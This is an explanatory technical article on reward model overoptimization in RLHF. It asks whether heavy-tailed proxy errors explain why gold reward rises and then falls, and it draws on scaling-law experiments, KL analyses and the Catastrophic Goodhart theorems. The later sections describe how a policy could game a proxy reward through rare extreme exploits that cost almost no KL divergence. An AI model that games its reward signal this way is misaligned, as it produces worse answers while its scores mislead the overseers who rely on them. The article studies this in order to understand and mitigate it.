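# Do reward overoptimization curves fit a heavy-tailed error explanation?

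## Proxy rewards, optimization pressure and heavy tails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People cannot grade every answer that comes up in training, so developers first train a reward model to predict human judgments, then adjust the language model until its answers score well on the reward model. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and the usual warning about proxies is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, as reward model scores climb, the real quality of the answers typically improves at first and then gets worse. Researchers call the second phase overoptimization. They disagree about its cause, and one proposed cause is how heavy-tailed the reward model's errors are.

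### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The raw material is a set of pairwise choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which summary was better. Their reward model was itself a language model with an extra output layer, which returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to choices:

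P(answer A beats answer B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

A score difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. The value of −log P is 0.13 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points and 2.13 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by 2 points. The formula uses only score differences, so the zero point is a convention, and adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

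Some of the imperfection comes from the labels. In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from an online course on the method, adds that preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, and reduce many qualities to one number. The rest comes from the model. Stiennon and colleagues note that a reward model has limited capacity and learns from a small number of comparisons over a narrow range of summaries. The training loss doesn't directly constrain its scores on kinds of answers missing from those comparisons. For example, on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, their smaller reward model scored a good summary higher about two-thirds of the time when "What should I do?" was added to the end.

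### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

The language model that produces the answers goes by the name of "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, and the version that exists before any optimization is the initial policy. There are two common ways of optimizing it against a reward model. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone: draw n answers to the prompt, score them all, keep the top one. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters, usually with an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO), so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers often subtract a penalty for straying from the initial policy π₀, which makes the full reward for a policy π

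R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The summarization work used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those in the reward model's training data.

The average of that logarithm over the new policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far optimization has moved the policy:

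KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies coincide, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of sampling until an answer lands in some chosen set. The KL divergence of that procedure is minus the logarithm of the set's probability, so sampling until an answer is in the top 1% gives a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats.

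Best-of-100 is a softer version of the same selection and costs about one nat less. To get its exact price, rank all possible answers by reward model score and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Under the initial policy u is uniform. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and this is also the ratio of new to old probability that goes inside the logarithm. The average of log u under the new density is −1/n. Hence

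KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The last column gives d because Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) express their results in d in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reasoning that KL behaves like a squared distance. Increasing the number of samples sixtyfold, from 1,000 to 60,000, adds only about four nats, so best-of-n suits small amounts of optimization. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

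The formula's derivation treats u as continuous, which assumes that no answer comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000 and keeps rising with n. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that repeats among the n draws are rare. That is a safe assumption for paragraph-length answers, but it may fail for a prompt with a two-word answer and tens of thousands of draws, in which case the formula overstates the KL divergence.

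KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence, both on the way to the peak and past it. A policy can change in ways that don't affect reward, and those changes still increase the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that, at equal average reward, labelers judged summaries from the two methods to be similar in quality, although the PPO policy had moved farther from its starting point.

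### Gold reward, proxy reward and error

To watch quality fall, someone has to measure quality, and human judgments in the required numbers are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labelers with a large reward model and treated its score as the truth. This is the gold reward. The gold model labels pairs of answers, smaller reward models train on those labels, and the experimenters optimize against one of the smaller models, whose score is the proxy reward. Every answer then has two scores. Write V for the gold reward, U for the proxy reward and X for the error, the difference between them:

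U = V + X

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which supplies the main theory of heavy-tailed error, uses the same split. The gold model is also a model, so its score can differ from what people want, and the experiment does not measure that difference.

One prompt in the best-of-n runs is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48, so the error was −0.25. With n = 100, the selected answer was worse. It was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90, a gold score of −0.34 and an error of 1.23. With n = 30,000, it was a passage about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score fluctuates like this on a single prompt, and its rise and fall becomes clear only in the average over many prompts.

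Subtracting one score from another requires a common scale. Gao and colleagues shift every reward model so that the initial policy averages zero, which puts the baseline at V = 0. They also scale the gold scores to a variance of one and recalibrate the proxies. The choice of scale affects how the error X depends on V. If a proxy returned twice the gold score, X would equal V. The error would then be completely determined by quality, but optimizing the proxy would do no harm. Because U = V + X is true by definition, the content of a theory built on it comes entirely from its assumptions about X.

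Two such assumptions matter most. The first is about whether the error is independent of the answer's true quality. An independent error has the same distribution at every level of quality, so bad answers are no more likely than good ones to be scored far too high. The second is about the tail of the error distribution.

### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability of very large values, P(X > x) for large x. In the definition that Kwa and colleagues use, X is heavy-tailed if

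e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

The tail of a heavy-tailed variable shrinks more slowly than any exponential. X is light-tailed if e^(tx)·P(X > x) stays bounded for some positive t. The exponential distribution, with P(X > x) = e^−x, is light-tailed, since the product goes to zero when t = ½. The normal distribution has a far lighter tail, which shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). A lognormal variable, one whose logarithm is normal, is heavy-tailed. So is Student's t distribution, whose tail with three degrees of freedom shrinks only like 1/x³.

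The table gives the probability that a draw from each of the four distributions exceeds 3, 5, 10 and 20, with all four shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column gives the level that draws from each distribution exceed once in 60,000 on average.

| Distribution | Tail | > 3 | > 5 | > 10 | > 20 | Once in 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | light | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 4.1 |
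| Exponential | light | 1.8 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 |
| Lognormal (σ = 1) | heavy | 1.8 × 10⁻² | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 |
| Student t (3 degrees of freedom) | heavy | 6.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 23 |

The exponential distribution exceeds thresholds of 3 and 5 more often than the t distribution does, and the order reverses only at higher thresholds. Whether a tail is heavy depends on its behavior in the limit, so a modest sample can easily give the wrong impression.

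The distinction matters for optimization because light-tailed and heavy-tailed variables produce large sums in different ways. Suppose two independent variables from the same row of the table add up to 10. If both are normal, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 and 0. If both follow the t distribution, 10 and 0 is about 45 times as likely as 5 and 5. When the two variables are V and X and both have light tails, a very high proxy score usually contains some of each. When the error has a much heavier tail than V, a very high score is nearly all error. Kwa and colleagues proved theorems about the consequences.

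The definition applies to the distribution of errors over answers drawn from the initial policy, so the same reward model may have light-tailed errors for one policy and heavy-tailed errors for another. A language model with a limit on input length can receive only finitely many inputs, so its scores have a maximum and, strictly speaking, are never heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

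### Why the fall needs explaining

Ordinary random noise would not make gold reward fall. If gold reward V and proxy error X are independent and normal, expected gold reward rises linearly with the proxy score, with slope Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward corresponds to only half a point of gold reward on average.

Experiments show a different pattern, in which quality rises and then falls. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies against an early reward model, labelers found that light optimization improved the summaries but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward rise and then fall under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and the pattern was regular enough for them to fit curves to it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*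 describes the same pattern as recurring in RLHF training runs, with training reward continuing to climb while downstream evaluations peak and decline.

Five explanations are on offer:

- The reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so strong selection finds answers with extreme errors in place of good answers.
- The errors are light-tailed but depend on true quality, and the answers with the largest errors in their favor tend to be bad ones.
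- Optimization carries the policy to answers unlike those on which the reward model trained, where its scores no longer track quality (distribution shift).
- The reward model is too small, or has seen too few comparisons, to learn the gold reward accurately.
- The reward model has picked up a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, and optimization pushes the favored feature past the point where it does any good.

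More than one of these five hypotheses can be true, because the first two describe the statistical form of the error and the other three describe its source. A length bias, for example, could in principle produce either kind of tail.

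## What the overoptimization experiments measured

All five explanations of overoptimization can predict that quality eventually falls, so an explanation also has to predict the correct shape of the curves. The most detailed curves come from Gao and colleagues, and several later experiments are based on their design.

### The design

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human judgments for InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. They then had it write pairs of answers and marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the winner. They made 100,000 such comparisons, held out 10%, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left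 out two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

The labels contained no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as better, even when the two scores were nearly equal. The proxies' errors therefore came from imperfect learning of the gold model, not from inconsistent labels. Human labelers are much less consistent, so in this respect an accurate proxy was easier to train than in real RLHF.

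The researchers optimized the policy with best-of-n, up to n = 60,000, and with PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that tested the penalty.

Best-of-n allows a shortcut that gives the whole curve from one pool of answers. Draw N answers to a prompt, rank them by proxy reward, and consider every possible subset of size n. The answer in position i from the bottom is the best in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C counts combinations. Hence

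average gold reward at n = Σ V(i) · C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

The top answer in the pool gets n/N of the weight, so a single answer per prompt makes up half of the estimate at n = N/2 and all of it at n = N. The right-hand end of a best-of-n curve, where one would look for a decline, is therefore its noisiest part. Neighboring points also share most of their answers, so the curve looks smoother than a series of independent measurements would.

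### Two formulas for gold reward

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward above the baseline, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The fitted constant α sets how fast gold reward rises, and the fitted constant β sets how strongly the curve bends down. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient of the same name. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit proxies of every size, while β was smaller for larger proxies.

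The researchers found these formulas by trying candidates on the data and did not derive them from a theory of reward model error. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. The researchers also tried d(α − βd^γ), which has one more constant, and the best fits had a small γ. This family of formulas includes the best-of-n formula at γ = 1 and approaches the reinforcement learning formula as γ shrinks toward zero.

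For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β, so gold reward peaks there at a height of α²/4β. (The caption of Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted peak scores prints α/2β, which is the peak's location, not its height.) Gold reward returns to the baseline at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times its KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward curve is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is β·e^(α/β − 1). Gold reward returns to the baseline when log d = α/β. The distance there is e times the distance at the peak, and the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence at the peak.

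If we divide distance by its value at the peak, giving s = d/d_peak, and divide gold reward by its peak value, both constants cancel. The best-of-n formula becomes s(2 − s) and the reinforcement learning formula becomes s(1 − log s).

| KL, as a multiple of KL at the peak | Best-of-n fit | Reinforcement learning fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
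| 7.4 | −1.95 | 0 |

So α and β determine where gold reward peaks and how high, but not what fraction of the peak gain is lost at a given multiple of the peak's KL divergence. In the fits, a policy at twice that KL divergence has lost only 17% of the peak gain under best-of-n and 8% under reinforcement learning. The decline starts gently, so an explanation in which gold reward collapses right after the peak would not match the fits.

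The rising half of the curve is easier to account for than the falling half. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that if the gold rewards of the initial policy's answers are normal with standard deviation σ, no policy at KL divergence K can gain more than σ√(2K). The proof rests on a general inequality from information theory, which gives

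gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). In terms of d, this upper bound is 1.41σd, a straight line through the origin. A perfect proxy gets close to the bound. The best of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24 standard deviations, and the bound for that selection is 3.44. Selection alone should therefore produce a term like αd, and the disagreement is over the term that Gao and colleagues subtract from it.

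### How far the fits reach

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new measurements well. This advance prediction is stronger evidence for the formula than a fit made afterward would be. However, the extrapolation was shorter than the 60-fold increase in n might imply, because d grew only from 2.43 to 3.16. They also tested extrapolation for reinforcement learning, by fitting the early part of each curve and comparing the fit with the later part, but they had not chosen that formula in advance.

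Far enough from the initial policy, both formulas give a gold reward that is below the baseline and falls without limit. Independent error can't push best-of-n below the baseline, however heavy its tail. A better answer is always more likely to be selected when the error is independent, so selection can't favor bad answers on average. A measured best-of-n curve clearly below the baseline would therefore rule out independence.

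The fitted curves imply that gold reward eventually returns to baseline for every proxy with a positive β, whether or not anyone has optimized far enough to see it. A claim that some curve crossed the baseline therefore has to rest on the measured points. In the formula, the return comes at four times the KL divergence of the peak. At large n the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so a peak at n samples implies a return at about n⁴/20. If gold reward peaks at n = 100, the predicted return is at about 5 million samples. It would fall within 60,000 samples only if gold reward peaked by about n = 32.

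The horizontal positions are also slightly uncertain because the KL formula for best-of-n is only an upper bound, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) also note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. The true curve may therefore fall more steeply than the plotted one.

### KL penalties, and gold reward against proxy reward

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy but did not measurably change the gold reward at a given divergence, so it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

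"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also plots gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike on this plot. Reinforcement learning at first needs more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. Still, a given proxy reward corresponds to roughly similar gold reward under two very different algorithms. This favors explanations based on the relation between the two rewards over any that depend on the details of PPO.

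### Averages and single prompts

The gold score follows a smooth hump when averaged across prompts, but not on every prompt. On the riddle about something full of holes that still holds water, the score was highest at the final point, n = 30,000, so someone who saw only this prompt would conclude that heavy optimization works.

Curves averaged over prompts don't show how a loss is spread across those prompts. A fall of 0.1 in the average could mean that every prompt loses 0.1, or that one prompt in ten loses a full point while the rest don't change. These are quite different kinds of error, so knowing which occurred would help to tell the explanations apart.

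### Curves from human judges

Stiennon and colleagues had already found the decline with human judges, which suggests it is not just a quirk of using one reward model to judge another. They trained a set of policies against an earlier reward model of 1.3 billion parameters, using PPO with different KL penalties. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The curve shows how often labelers preferred the policy's summary. A rate of 50% means parity with the Reddit users, not with the initial policy, which is the baseline in the gold reward plots.

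Penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 against this reward model produced policies 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the starting policy. The study also includes a policy at 250 nats, well past the point where the reward model's predictions stopped matching the labelers' preferences. Each point on this curve is a separate training run, whereas Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curves each follow one run as it proceeds. If the KL penalty works like early stopping, this difference should not matter much. But the curve plots a preference rate, which must lie between 0% and 100%, so it is not a direct test of formulas for an unbounded gold reward.

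The same project also tried best-of-n with ROUGE as the proxy. ROUGE is an unlearned metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Labelers' preference for the selected summaries peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the learned reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Overoptimization therefore also occurs with proxies that are not neural networks trained on comparisons, so explanations that rely on how such networks fail will not cover every case.

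### Curves without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on human comparisons without building a reward model first. For a pair in which people preferred answer A to answer B, they compute

z = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

and change the policy so as to reduce a loss that depends on z. Here β is again the coefficient that keeps the policy near its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known of these methods, uses the loss −log σ(z). This is the usual reward model loss, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. Two alternatives are IPO, with the loss (z − 1)², and SLiC, with max(0, 1 − z).

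In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data with all three losses and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. Under every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while KL divergence kept increasing. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately.

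They then fitted d(α − β log d) to the win rates and were surprised that it worked. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, did about as well. Because two different formulas fit the same rise and fall about equally well, a good fit to either is weak evidence about the cause. Deriving d(α − β log d) from heavy-tailed error would therefore add little support for that explanation by itself, and the lack of a derivation would be weak evidence against rival explanations.

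These curves pose a further problem for every explanation that starts from U = V + X. During training, a direct alignment algorithm neither samples answers from the policy nor scores them. The policy defines an implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), but the algorithm doesn't search for answers that score highly on it. Rafailov and colleagues think these curves may have different causes from the similar curves in ordinary RLHF.

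### Replications with open models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with publicly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts, up to n = 12,500 (8.4 nats), and PPO for 3,000 steps. To imitate disagreement among human labelers, they also trained proxies after mislabeling 25% of the comparisons.

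Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with PPO. With best-of-n, they found the decline difficult to observe using clean labels, so they used the mislabeled data to bring it out. Label noise isn't necessary for the decline, because Gao and colleagues saw it in best-of-n with perfectly clean labels. Coste and colleagues stopped at a smaller n, which may explain the whole difference, but the models and the training data also differed.

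The single-proxy curves are averages over five proxies trained on identical data with different random seeds. In the individual best-of-n curves, one of the five proxies did not overoptimize at all, and it had the highest loss on held-out comparisons. So averaging hides variation between proxies as well as between prompts, and loss on held-out comparisons did not predict which proxies would overoptimize.

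The most recent variant, by Aouad and colleagues, uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts from a 4-billion-parameter policy, enough for best-of-n to reach a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They also reweighted the same answers in proportion to e^(βU), where β now controls the strength of optimization. This reweighting is an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

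For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of optimization, then fitted a formula to how this maximum grows with the number of training comparisons. A curve has a maximum whether it falls afterwards or just flattens, so even their best fit, with an R² of 0.992, doesn't support any particular form of decline. They write that performance beyond the best point can "plateau or degrade." A small decline would also be hard to measure at the far end of their best-of-n curves, because at n = 8,192 the estimate comes from only 128 answers, one per prompt.

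Aouad and colleagues also looked at the distribution of gold scores for four of the prompts. All four had a longer tail on the side of bad answers (skewness between −0.75 and −0.22). For high proxy scores to reflect mostly error rather than quality, very good answers have to be rarer than very large errors. The four distributions are compatible with that, but they cover only four prompts and describe gold reward, not the error.

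### Where gold reward only levels off

Some curves did not turn down, including those from Coste and colleagues' best-of-n runs with clean labels. They also tested ensembles, scoring each answer with all five proxies and taking either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With these combined scores, best-of-n showed no decline in gold reward up to n = 12,500, even with mislabeled data. Gold reward still declined somewhat under PPO, but adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped that. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, gold reward stayed close to its best level.

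Taking the lowest of five scores can only remove errors that the five proxies don't share, so much of the harmful error in this setup must have varied with the random seed. Averaging the scores worked less well and still led to overoptimization under best-of-n with mislabeled data. This would be expected if one proxy's large overestimate can make a bad answer score highest.

A plateau in gold reward is informative about the proxy's errors only if KL divergence keeps growing, because gold reward also stops changing when the policy stops moving. With a single proxy, Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to eliminate the decline in PPO, which lowered gold reward. In the direct alignment experiments, the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, but IPO also kept policies closer to their starting point at the same value of β. Such runs may have ended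 before gold reward would have started to fall.

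## The case for heavy-tailed error

The heavy-tail explanation requires very few assumptions. If the proxy's errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than gold reward, optimization first raises gold reward above the baseline and eventually brings it back down. This happens even if the reward model has no bias toward bad answers and doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves.

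### Why ordinary error can't cause a decline

The argument starts from the straight-line relation between proxy and gold reward under independent normal error, which Gao and colleagues proved in an appendix:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Gao and colleagues call the effect regressional Goodhart. Selection partly favors responses whose errors happen to be positive, so gold reward always rises, but by less than proxy reward. For best-of-n, the average gold reward is the average maximum of n standard normal draws, multiplied by the standard deviation of V and by the correlation between V and U. When V and X both have standard deviation 1, the average gold reward is 2.3 at n = 1,000 and 3.0 at n = 60,000.

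Gao and colleagues use this result to interpret their fitted constants. Proxy reward grows roughly linearly with d, and they read the gap between its slope and the constant α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They conclude that the downward bend, governed by β, arises either because the noise violates the assumptions of the identity or because of some other mechanism. They favor distribution shift, whereas the heavy-tail explanation attributes the bend to the noise.

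*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, whatever the distribution of V, independent error never causes a decline if its density is log-concave. A density is log-concave if its logarithm curves downward or is straight, as with the normal, exponential and uniform distributions. To see why the result holds, compare a good answer with V = a and a bad one with V = b. Observing a proxy score u multiplies the odds in favor of the good answer by f(u − a)/f(u − b), where f is the density of the error. If f is log-concave, this ratio never falls as u rises, so a higher score is never evidence of a worse answer.

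A decline under independence therefore requires an error density that is not log-concave. Heavy-tailed densities are not log-concave, but neither are some bounded ones, such as a density with a small second bump far to the right.

### How gold reward returns to the baseline

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, model optimization as keeping only answers whose proxy score is at least t, and study how average gold reward changes as t grows. An answer with gold reward v passes if its error X is at least t − v, so selection multiplies its probability by a factor proportional to P(X ≥ t − v). The change in average gold reward depends on how much larger this factor is for answers with higher gold reward.

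The table compares an answer with V = 1 and an answer with V = −1. Each entry is the ratio of their chances of passing the threshold, P(X > t − 1)/P(X > t + 1).

| Error tail | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 32,000 | 590 million | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |
| Exponential, P(X > x) = e^−x | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x³ | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.06 |

With normal error, raising the threshold increases the better answer's advantage. With exponential error, the advantage stays constant, so gold reward levels off, at exactly 1 if V is standard normal. With the power law, the advantage disappears because an error of 101 is nearly as likely as an error of 99. A very high score then contains almost no information about quality, so the selected answers are average.

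The formal version is Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues. It assumes that V and X are independent and that

- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞ for two independent draws of X;
- the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor, so that t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

It follows that E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞. Being subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two draws is very large, one of them is almost always very large and the other is ordinary. Lognormal and power-law distributions are subexponential, as are distributions with tails like e^(−√x).

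The proof splits the possible values of V into four regions, using a cutoff h(t) that grows more slowly than t. For a 1/x³ tail, h(t) = √t works.

1. When V is below −h(t), the answer is very bad. Such answers are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error than others to pass.
2. When V is between −h(t) and h(t), the chance of passing is almost the same for every answer, so V keeps its original distribution. As t grows, this region comes to contain nearly all of the selected answers.
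3. When V is between h(t) and t − h(t), both V and X must be fairly large. Subexponential error makes that much less likely than one enormous error.
4. When V is above t − h(t), the answer passes mostly on its own merits. These answers have gold rewards of about t or more, so even a few of them could raise the average. The third assumption makes them rare enough that their contribution still goes to zero.

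The third assumption is essential. If V has the heavier tail instead, the error returns to its average and all of the optimization improves quality.

Theorem 5 describes only the limit, but it implies that average gold reward rises and then falls. Under independence, moderate selection on U raises average gold reward above the baseline, so if extreme selection brings it back to the baseline, it must peak in between. Gui and colleagues prove the equivalent result for best-of-n when gold reward is bounded.

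The theory also predicts the shape of the fall in gold reward. The following figures are an original calculation. They assume that V is standard normal and that X follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Gold reward under best-of-n then peaks at about n = 40. The last column gives the value of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula at the same multiple of the peak's KL divergence.

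| n | KL, as a multiple of KL at the peak | Gold reward | Share of peak | Share of peak in the best-of-n fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.27 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 60,000 | 3.7 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Both curves have lost most of the gain by the last row. The heavy-tailed curve falls quickly and then flattens out above the baseline, while the fitted curve falls slowly at first, gets steeper, and would soon cross the baseline. A lighter power law or a smaller error would make the early fall gentler, so the mismatch in the middle rows isn't evidence against heavy tails in general. The flattening is harder to avoid, because if V is normal and the error's tail shrinks like 1/x^k, expected gold reward at a very high proxy score u is about (k + 1)·Var(V)/u, which approaches zero more and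 more slowly.

Thomas and Kwa say that both of their main assumptions fail in practice. Training does more than select on a score, and quality and error are unlikely to be independent, because ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to judge. One commenter on the post argued that real proxies track the goal in familiar situations but not in others, which is very different from independent noise.

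### High proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

Kwa and colleagues show that heavy tails can also make the KL penalty ineffective in reinforcement learning. They prove in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

To construct P, pick a large threshold t and raise the total probability of values above t to c/t, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. Values above t are at least t, so they add about c or more to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about

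(c/t) · log(1/P(X > t))

If X has a heavy tail, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows, but the gain in the mean does not.

For example, suppose the probability that the t-distributed error in the last table exceeds 1,000 is raised to 0.5%. Values above that threshold average about 1,500, so the mean rises by 7.5 standard deviations, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of values above one million to 0.0005% increases the mean by the same amount with 0.00015 nats. The same increase takes 28 nats for a normal distribution and 5.4 for an exponential distribution.

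Theorem 3 extends the result from distributions of scores to language models. It assumes that the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the initial policy, that generating a token appends it to the text, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof reweights whole answers by a factor that depends only on their score. Answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the reweighted and original distributions of answers equals the KL divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores. The new policy picks each token with its conditional probability under the reweighted distribution. Each partial text can be generated by only one sequence of tokens, so this policy reproduces the reweighted distribution exactly.

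Neither theorem requires independence. If gold reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence must have almost the baseline gold reward. For normally distributed V, the σ√(2K) bound from Aouad and colleagues limits the change to 0.017 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. About one in 200,000 samples from this policy would be absurd, and the rest would be ordinary answers.

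These results show that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. Under a fixed KL penalty, they think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both grow without limit, possibly along with gold reward. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence near a target value. Their argument considers a policy that can adjust the quality of its normal answers and the frequency and severity of its exploits. Within a fixed KL budget, quality can add only a bounded amount to proxy reward, while severity can add an unbounded amount. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, the policy loses little of it by giving up quality to make the exploits more severe. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect gold reward to end up near the baseline, though they present this as a plausible argument, not a theorem.

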